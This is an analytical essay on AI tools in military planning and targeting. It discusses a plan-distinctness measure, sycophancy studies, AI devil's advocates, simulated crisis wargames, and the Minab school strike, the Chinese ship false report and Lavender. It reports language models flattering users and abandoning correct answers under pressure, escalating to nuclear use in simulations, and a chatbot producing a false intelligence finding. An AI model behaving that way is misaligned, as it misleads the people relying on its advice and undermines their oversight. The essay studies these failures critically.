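A staff can measure variety by listing the decisions that matter and counting how many of them two plans answer differently. Kott and colleagues mention several that would belong on the list, including the composition of the force, the main and supporting efforts, and the use of terrain. If two plans differ on *k* of *n* decisions, their distinctness is

*d* = *k* / *n*.

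It is 0 for identical plans and 1 for plans that differ on everything. The six decisions in the landing give this comparison:

| Decision | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port | Main | Main | Northern |
| Landing day | Monday | Tuesday | Monday |
| First ashore | Engineers | Engineers | Light infantry |
| Protection of ships | Naval escorts | Naval escorts | Air patrols |
| Reserve | At sea | At sea | At sea |
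| Supply inland | Road | Road | Rail |

Plans A and B differ on one decision out of six, so their distinctness is 0.17. A and C score 0.67, and B and C score 0.83. The average of the three scores is 0.56, which looks respectable, so a reader who sees only the average could miss that B is nearly a copy of A. A better summary counts two plans as versions of one option when their distinctness is below some threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, the staff has two options.

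The same rule applies to the 300 attacks. If an attack involves eight important decisions and the software varies only the aircraft, weapon and take-off time, no pair of plans can score above 0.375, so all 300 count as one option.

The measure gives the landing day as much weight as the port, although a staff could correct this by assigning weights before it sees the plans. Someone also has to list the decisions, and a staff that has not thought of landing by air will leave it out. High distinctness does not prove quality, since a foolish plan can be very different from a good one. The measure is still more informative than a count of plans, and the Air Force could report it from data it probably already has.

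Distinct plans can still depend on the same assumptions. Plans A and C would both fail if the host government refused to admit any foreign troops, so the staff also needs a list of the assumptions its plans share.

### What planners at US Forces Japan observed

Some evidence on assumptions comes from US Forces Japan, where planners used language models in their campaign planning, as Denzel (2026) describes in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*. Denzel, a Marine Corps planner there, and colleagues worked mainly on classified networks, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet through Maven. They also experimented with Ask Sage, a service that offers models from several companies.

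The models helped them produce and revise coherent drafts much faster. But the drafts tended to give competing objectives equal weight, which made a plan look complete even though its hardest choices had not been made. In the landing, a draft might call for seizing the port quickly and keeping it undamaged. Both aims are sensible, but even a well-written sentence about balancing them would not help the officer on the quay decide which comes first when an enemy unit barricades itself beside the cranes.

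Denzel has seen staffs treat such drafts as a substitute for a decision by the commander. He argues that better data or prompts cannot solve this, because someone has to choose which objective matters most and the answer cannot be found in the data. His argument is persuasive about who must choose, but it does not rule out software that marks where a choice is missing. He proposes something close to this himself: staffs would show the commander several AI-generated ways of framing a problem, with an analysis of where each one fails.

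His team did something similar when it tried to define the command's purpose. US Forces Japan has to keep forces ready, manage an alliance, carry out policy and conduct diplomacy. The models generated one tidy account after another, each emphasising one role at the expense of others. After comparing how these accounts failed, the planners concluded that no single account would work. They recommended that the commander accept three roles, each with its own missions.

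In effect, the planners caught their false assumption that one purpose could organise the whole command. The models made it easy to try the assumption repeatedly, and the planners, rather than the models, noticed that it kept failing. This is the most encouraging case for advocates, but it is one planner's account, and no second team worked on the problem without AI. Denzel did not measure the time saved or the quality of the final plan.

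The method also depends on planners who want to see their drafts fail. A more hurried staff could have briefed the first draft. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, published an account by officers of an Army brigade who recorded a 20-minute planning discussion and had an AI-drafted operations order 30 minutes later. The draft followed the correct format and was based on what the officers had said. Working from the transcript helps avoid invented details, but an assumption that nobody mentioned would not be there for anyone to question. The account shows a gain in speed but does not compare quality.

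### Sycophancy

A language model asked to check a plan may agree too readily with the person who wrote it. This tendency, called sycophancy, comes partly from training. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which they prefer, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. People often prefer to hear that they are right, so the model can learn to agree. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after finding that it had made the model too flattering.

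Measured rates of sycophancy depend on how it is defined. *SycEval* (Fanous et al., 2025) asked three models mathematical and medical questions, then challenged their answers, and reported sycophantic behaviour in 58 percent of cases. These included cases where the model changed a wrong answer to a right one (about 44 percent of all cases) and cases where it changed a right answer to a wrong one (about 15 percent). The second group is more worrying for a planner, because the models gave up sound advice under pressure. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better or worse.

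In a 2026 study in *Science*, Myra Cheng and colleagues asked 11 models for advice about personal conflicts and other situations. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users had deceived someone. In experiments, participants who received a flattering response became more convinced that they were right and rated the response as better. A commander choosing between two tools by how helpful they seem might therefore choose the more sycophantic one.

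In the experiment closest to testing assumptions, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths (2026) had 557 people try to discover a rule with help from an AI. The task was a version of Wason's number puzzle, in which people tend to propose only examples that fit their guess. An ordinary language model reduced people's chance of finding the rule and raised their confidence about as much as a model instructed to be sycophantic did. When participants saw examples drawn without regard to their guess, they found the rule five times as often.

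Researchers measured whether people caught a false assumption and found that the ordinary model made them worse at it. True examples that fitted their guess were enough to mislead them. An intelligence officer who asks a model for reports that support her theory may likewise receive ten accurate ones even if the theory is wrong. It would be more useful to give the model the raw reports before mentioning any theory.

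The puzzle has a definite rule, and its participants worked without colleagues or professional knowledge. Officers with long experience of a particular enemy might resist a flattering model better. But they might also phrase their questions more confidently, which would give the model more to agree with.

### The machine as devil's advocate

If a model tends to agree, a staff can instruct it to disagree. Armies and businesses have long given people the job of disagreeing, and research on human critics shows what to expect. In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three ways for groups of management students to discuss a business case. In some groups, half the members criticised the other half's proposal. In others, the two halves argued for opposing plans based on opposing assumptions. The remaining groups sought consensus.

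Groups that argued for opposing plans and groups that criticised a single plan both produced better recommendations and assumptions than groups that sought consensus, though the consensus groups were happier with their decisions. Arguing for opposing plans brought out the best assumptions, probably because people had to build a plan on the opposite belief instead of only finding faults. If a staff's plan assumes that a harbour is open, they could copy this method by asking a model to write a full plan that assumes it is closed.

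In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking in a group than people who had been told to disagree. A language model told to object resembles the second kind of critic. Officers know that it would have objected to any plan, so they may discount its objections.

Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues (2024) tested an AI critic in groups making decisions with recommendations from another AI system. Some versions of the critic challenged the recommendation, while others challenged the group's majority opinion. They found some evidence that challenging the recommendation helped groups rely on it more appropriately. Adding a critic usually added little to the workload. People thought better of critics that could reply to them than of critics that only gave a fixed argument.

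This result supports using a model as a critic, at least against another machine's advice. The study measured how appropriately people relied on recommendations, which is related to catching false assumptions but easier to score because each case had a known answer. The groups had no commander, and nobody's career depended on the plan being criticized.

Criticism also takes time to answer, so a tired staff may begin to dismiss a long list of objections. It would be more practical to ask the tool for the three assumptions that would ruin every option if they were wrong, and for one quick way to check each.

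### Language models in simulated crises

Other researchers have let language models make decisions in simulated crises, mostly to study what a model does alone. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models, each time putting eight copies of one model in charge of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. All five models showed some tendency to escalate, and in rare cases they chose to use nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London set three newer models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 percent of the games, and no model chose to surrender.

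These results are a good reason to keep such models from controlling weapons. They are less informative about planning staffs, which can reject a recommendation, ask for another, or treat one as a warning about how a crisis might go. The games also measured choices within a scenario the researchers wrote, with no independent standard for the best plan.

In a wargame run by Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024), 214 national-security experts worked in teams on a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models simulated teams facing the same decisions. The models behaved fairly similarly to the experts overall but differed on particular actions. The simulated team members also tended to agree with each other, and giving them extreme backgrounds, such as pacifism or an aggressive personality, did not significantly change their choices.

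The last result weakens the case for filling a planning group with AI agents prompted to take different views of war. Writing "cautious logistician" and "bold commander" into two prompts may change how the agents talk without changing what they recommend. These were older models, so a staff should test its own by checking whether different agents produce distinct plans. The human teams and the models worked separately, so the experiment could not show whether a model's advice would have improved or worsened the experts' decisions.

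Variation from run to run is a separate problem. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) repeatedly gave five models the same military crises and asked for written recommendations. The answers differed in meaning, not only in wording. A commander who sees one recommendation may be seeing one of several that the model could have produced. Running the model ten times on the same prompt would reveal this and would take little effort.

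In Payne's games, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained when a crisis had no fixed end, but it escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. A headquarters that tested the model in an open-ended exercise would have learned little about the model's advice six hours before an ultimatum expired.

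## What AI-assisted military operations have shown

Wrong advice is harder to identify after a real operation than in an experiment, where researchers plant it themselves. Journalists and investigators have to work from secret databases and anonymous officials. They have looked closely at three cases: an American missile strike on an Iranian school, an American plan to board a Chinese ship, and Israel's use of the Lavender system to find people to bomb in Gaza. Each case became public because something seemed to have gone wrong, so they can't show how often AI tools mislead military staff, but they help show where an error entered the work and who had a chance to catch it.

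### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Counts of the dead differ. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers, while Amnesty International counted 156 people, 120 of them children. Bloomberg puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quoted a journalist who said nobody outside the Iranian government had confirmed any figure.

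The Pentagon opened a formal investigation that month and had not published it by mid-October. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from officials who took part and spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, whose reconstruction appeared as the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). CNN's unnamed sources add to this account and in one place seem to contradict it. Together, the reports give the following sequence:

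1. US databases listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. In 2013 the building did stand inside a military compound. By 2016, satellite images showed a fence and a separate entrance, and an image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch.
2. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and logged them, but in a system with no connection to the main database that targeting staff use.
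3. As war approached, analysts tried to update their target records. They began with mobile and more threatening sites and left fixed ones for later, as Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relates from CNN's reporting. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old.
4. The Guard's navy was high on the list of Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East. Staff fed the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and it emerged among the recommended targets for the first day.
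5. The site then went through human review. These reviews normally involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders.
6. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including the school.

If the aim is to hit the target, it makes sense to update records of mobile sites first, because missile launchers, unlike buildings, move. But a strike based on an outdated launcher record usually hits empty ground, while one based on an outdated building record can hit people who have since moved in.

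### Which errors the Minab evidence supports

There is strong evidence of bad data and an untested assumption. Every stage depended on the claim that the building belonged to the Revolutionary Guard, and that claim had been false for years before anyone entered it into Maven. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the classification stayed high throughout the reviews. If the reviewers all relied on the same entry, their reviews were not independent checks. The building was a school that operated openly, so a recent commercial photograph might have given one of them a reason to doubt the classification.

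The evidence for automation bias is thinner. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. If those people assumed an unflagged record was current, they made an omission error. The officials could not explain where the expectation came from. Palantir said it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that users often form their own idea of what such tools do, whatever the contract says.

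CNN's account from July suggests a different failure. Its three sources said that the Pentagon's targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were old and needed review, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of the sources said commanders did this for "expediency" and that it directly contributed to the strike on the school. If so, the commanders overrode a correct automated warning to save time, which is almost the reverse of automation bias.

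Both accounts may be true of different people. Senior commanders could have waived the warnings while the staff built the list, and officers who later saw only the entry in Maven could have assumed that someone had checked it. The Pentagon could settle this by disclosing whether the Minab record included a warning and who saw it.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials relied on satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. But an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the soccer pitch, since a 2018 image did. Either the officials' imagery was older than reported or too coarse to show these changes, or it showed them and nobody recognised them. In the last case, newer images alone would not have solved the problem.

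### Were people at fault?

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once directed the Pentagon's Maven project, blames the people in command, saying there is no excuse for failing to verify intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades while the armed forces concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. United Nations investigators also held the United States responsible, concluding that it had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" the target and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

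Much of the evidence supports this view. People left the classification uncorrected, set the deadline and decided how many staff would look for civilians. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the officials who described the inquiry were not sure one would have caught the mistake.

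Still, the officers took a tool into account in some of their decisions. An officer who believes that software checks for outdated records will reasonably spend his time on something else. The tool may therefore have changed what people did, even if they alone are responsible for the strike.

American staffs have made similar mistakes without modern AI. In May 1999, US bombers aiming for a Yugoslav military supply office hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. That July, CIA Director George Tenet told Congress that analysts had located the office wrongly, and that the databases meant to catch such errors still placed the embassy at an address it had left in 1996. An intelligence officer questioned the target before the attack, but the strike went ahead.

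So bad data and a failed review could have led to the strike on the school even without AI. Maven may have had more effect on the scale and pace of the operation. Investigators told Bloomberg that preparing target lists took several minutes with Maven, compared with hours in past conflicts. Faster drafting does not shorten the time needed to examine a building. If re-examining each site takes half an hour, 1,000 sites need 500 hours of work, or a little over two days for 20 analysts on 12-hour shifts. A command that bases its schedule on drafting time will not leave enough time for these checks. With a slower tool, Central Command would probably have struck fewer targets that day, although Minab might still have been one of them.

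### An unfinished inquiry

Reports about the inquiry are hard to reconcile. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had held off on ordering a standard intelligence review that would help determine what happened. But officials told Bloomberg in September that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. The command may have finished its part without the intelligence review. If so, the final report could be weakest in explaining why the record stayed wrong for so long.

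In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Hegseth meant to delay publishing the report until after the US elections at the earliest. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, but the 30 days do not begin while the Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing. The US government has not accepted responsibility for the strike, although Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

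### The Chinese ship

The false claim at Minab predated the software, but in the spring of 2026 a chatbot apparently produced one itself. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed sources.

According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

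Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation. One source said the episode "almost started a war".

The story is less well supported than the one about Minab. BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs* attributes the general preparations to four sources but the aircraft and the boarding party to only two. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, and the Pentagon did not comment. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* qualifies its discussion of what the episode means with "if true".

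If the account is right, the analyst made a commission error. The intelligence given to the chatbot may have been accurate, since the reported mistake was in what the chatbot produced from it. The analyst probably also acted in haste, but this is less certain. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure on analysts to produce and distribute intelligence quickly, and that younger analysts may trust the tools too readily, but they were describing the profession in general.

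The second use of AI may have done more harm than the first. Officers know to ask where a chatbot's reply came from, but a report in the standard format looks like the work of an analyst who has weighed the sources. Officers had reason to trust the format when writing such a report required that work. Software can now put any text into the format within seconds, so the format is no longer evidence that anyone weighed the sources. A command could restore some of the lost information by requiring analysts to mark which judgments came from a model and to attach the original manifest.

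The report also deserved more doubt than usual because very few ships carry parts for nuclear weapons, and even a fairly accurate tool will mostly raise false alarms about something so rare. Patriot's missile labels were likewise least trustworthy when real missiles were few. A finding like this should therefore be checked against the raw intelligence before anyone orders an aircraft to take off.

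People did eventually check, and the check worked. It may have been a routine safeguard that worked late, if officers must review the underlying intelligence for every boarding, or the United States may have been lucky that one officer was suspicious. US officials told CNN that there is no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before a command uses it in an operation, which makes luck more plausible.

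Intelligence agencies can also make this mistake without a chatbot. In 1993, US officials believed that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. Governments had time to argue about the analysts' conclusion and arrange the search. One of CNN's sources said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," and in 2026 AI probably shortened the time from manifest to formal report.

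### The dispute over Lavender

One hurried analyst could explain the Chinese ship incident, but the dispute over the Lavender system concerns an army that allegedly made quick approval its normal practice. In *‘Lavender’* (2024), Yuval Abraham of +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, reported that the Israeli army used the system to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad after the attack of 7 October 2023. Six Israeli intelligence officers spoke to him anonymously.

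By their account, Lavender gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants, based on signs such as their contacts and how often they changed phones. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 percent correct. After that check, about two weeks into the war, the army allowed officers to adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a bombing, mainly to make sure the person was a man.

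That check would catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, because the armed groups' fighters were men, but not a male police officer or rescue worker whose phone records resembled a militant's. A proper check would have taken far longer. One officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each.

The army rejected this account. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of people it could attack, and that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts can be true, because the army was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did in the first weeks of the war.

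The two sides contradict each other about the software. The army said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. The Guardian later reported that an Israeli intelligence colonel had described at a 2023 conference how data science helped his unit find unknown members of an armed group by starting from members it already knew. He did not name Lavender, but his talk makes the army's denial harder to accept as a general statement.

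Later reporting focused more on what commanders had chosen to permit. In the New York Times investigation *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024), Patrick Kingsley and colleagues found that on the first day of the war, the military leadership authorised mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. In earlier conflicts, officers had often approved such strikes only if they expected no civilian deaths, and limits of ten or more were rare. The reporters also criticised the army's use of unproven AI methods to find new targets. The army acknowledged changing its rules but said it followed the law.

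People set the limit on civilian deaths and the score at which a name went on the list. One of Abraham's sources said that the number of marked people changed all the time, because it depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. Lowering the cut-off score adds names that the software rated as less likely to be operatives. If a list of 10,000 people contains 500 mistakes and the next 27,000 names contain 3,200, mistakes make up 10 percent of the longer list but almost 12 percent of the added names. A check of several hundred names measures the accuracy of the list only as it stood that day, so a commander needs a new check whenever he lowers the cut-off.

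Automation bias may therefore not be the right name for what the officers described. If commanders knew that roughly one name in ten was wrong and approved the list anyway, they may have judged its accuracy correctly and accepted the resulting deaths. Training them to be more sceptical of software would not change that decision. But an individual officer who treated a name as certain would still make a commission error whenever the name was wrong.

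In the experiments, Israeli personnel were less willing to approve strikes when the intelligence came from AI, which is some evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever software proposes. But Abraham's sources described constant pressure from superiors for more targets, which survey participants do not face.

Commanders could have raised the limit on civilian deaths without any AI, and people have compiled faulty target lists by hand. But analysts probably could not have picked out tens of thousands of individuals within weeks by reading files. Abraham's sources said that the army had previously reserved the bombing of private homes for senior militants, whose identities officers checked at length. In this case, AI seems to have made it practical to apply a permissive policy on a scale that analysts could not have reached by hand.

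### What Central Command changed after Minab

Central Command responded to the Minab strike partly by using more AI. According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven. The software now reassesses the intelligence behind a target, flags anomalies and inconsistencies, and helps analysts determine whether a building has a military or civilian use. The command has also added open-source intelligence about civilian activity and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures.

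Some of these changes address what went wrong. The walls and playground at Minab were visible in commercial images, so checking open sources would have given reviewers evidence independent of the old database entry. A rule that staff must update the information on every fixed site would have covered a building that analysts had put off reviewing.

Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. There are good reasons to keep software from rewriting intelligence records, but this means a person has to make the correction. If Maven flags a school and the staff removes it from today's list without changing the record, the next staff to use the database may nominate the school again. The analyst in 2019 also saw the truth but recorded it where it did not help.

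New warnings also do little if commanders ignore them. If CNN's sources are right, the targeting systems had already marked some records as outdated before the strike. A stricter rule would keep a flagged target off the list until a named officer had resolved the problem and recorded how. Because this would slow an operation, the command would have to adopt the rule and decide who may waive it before a war.

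The recheck could also give staff more reason to trust Maven when it raises no warning. Before the strike, some personnel wrongly expected Maven to detect stale intelligence. It now detects some, so that expectation is more reasonable and harder to discourage. Suppose 20 of 1,000 planned targets have outdated classifications, and human reviewers working alone would catch half, letting ten through. The table shows how many would get through with a recheck, assuming staff act on every correct flag and the errors it misses are no harder for people to spot.

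| | Software flags 12 of the 20 | Software flags 8 of the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers examine unflagged targets as carefully as before | 4 | 6 |
| Reviewers stop examining unflagged targets | 8 | 12 |

If reviewers stop looking at unflagged targets, the recheck helps only when the software finds a larger share of the errors than people used to find. In the table people found 50 percent, so software that finds 40 percent would let more errors through. Nobody has published either rate for Maven. Central Command could estimate both in exercises by planting outdated records among real ones and counting how many the software flags and how many its officers find without it.

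In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) defends the general idea of using AI to strengthen oversight. He thinks Western armed forces cannot keep their present form of human review at the speed of AI-assisted targeting, and that they should redesign it before they fully integrate these systems. He wants allied governments to agree now on which judgments must stay with people. In British practice, he writes, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. A lawful strike can still be unwise if it angers a government whose help the coalition needs.

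That division suggests using the new software checks to compare database entries with recent photographs, a tedious task that people skip when hurried. Software is less suited to deciding how much doubt about a building should stop a strike, because that depends on the strike's value and who might be inside.

A person also has to resolve each flag. If the software correctly flags 12 outdated targets and mistakenly flags 5 percent of the 980 sound ones, the staff has 61 flags to investigate. If each takes an hour, a civilian-harm team of ten could finish in a day. The one person left on Central Command's team after the cuts would have needed more than a week, and the command has since refilled only a few of the posts.
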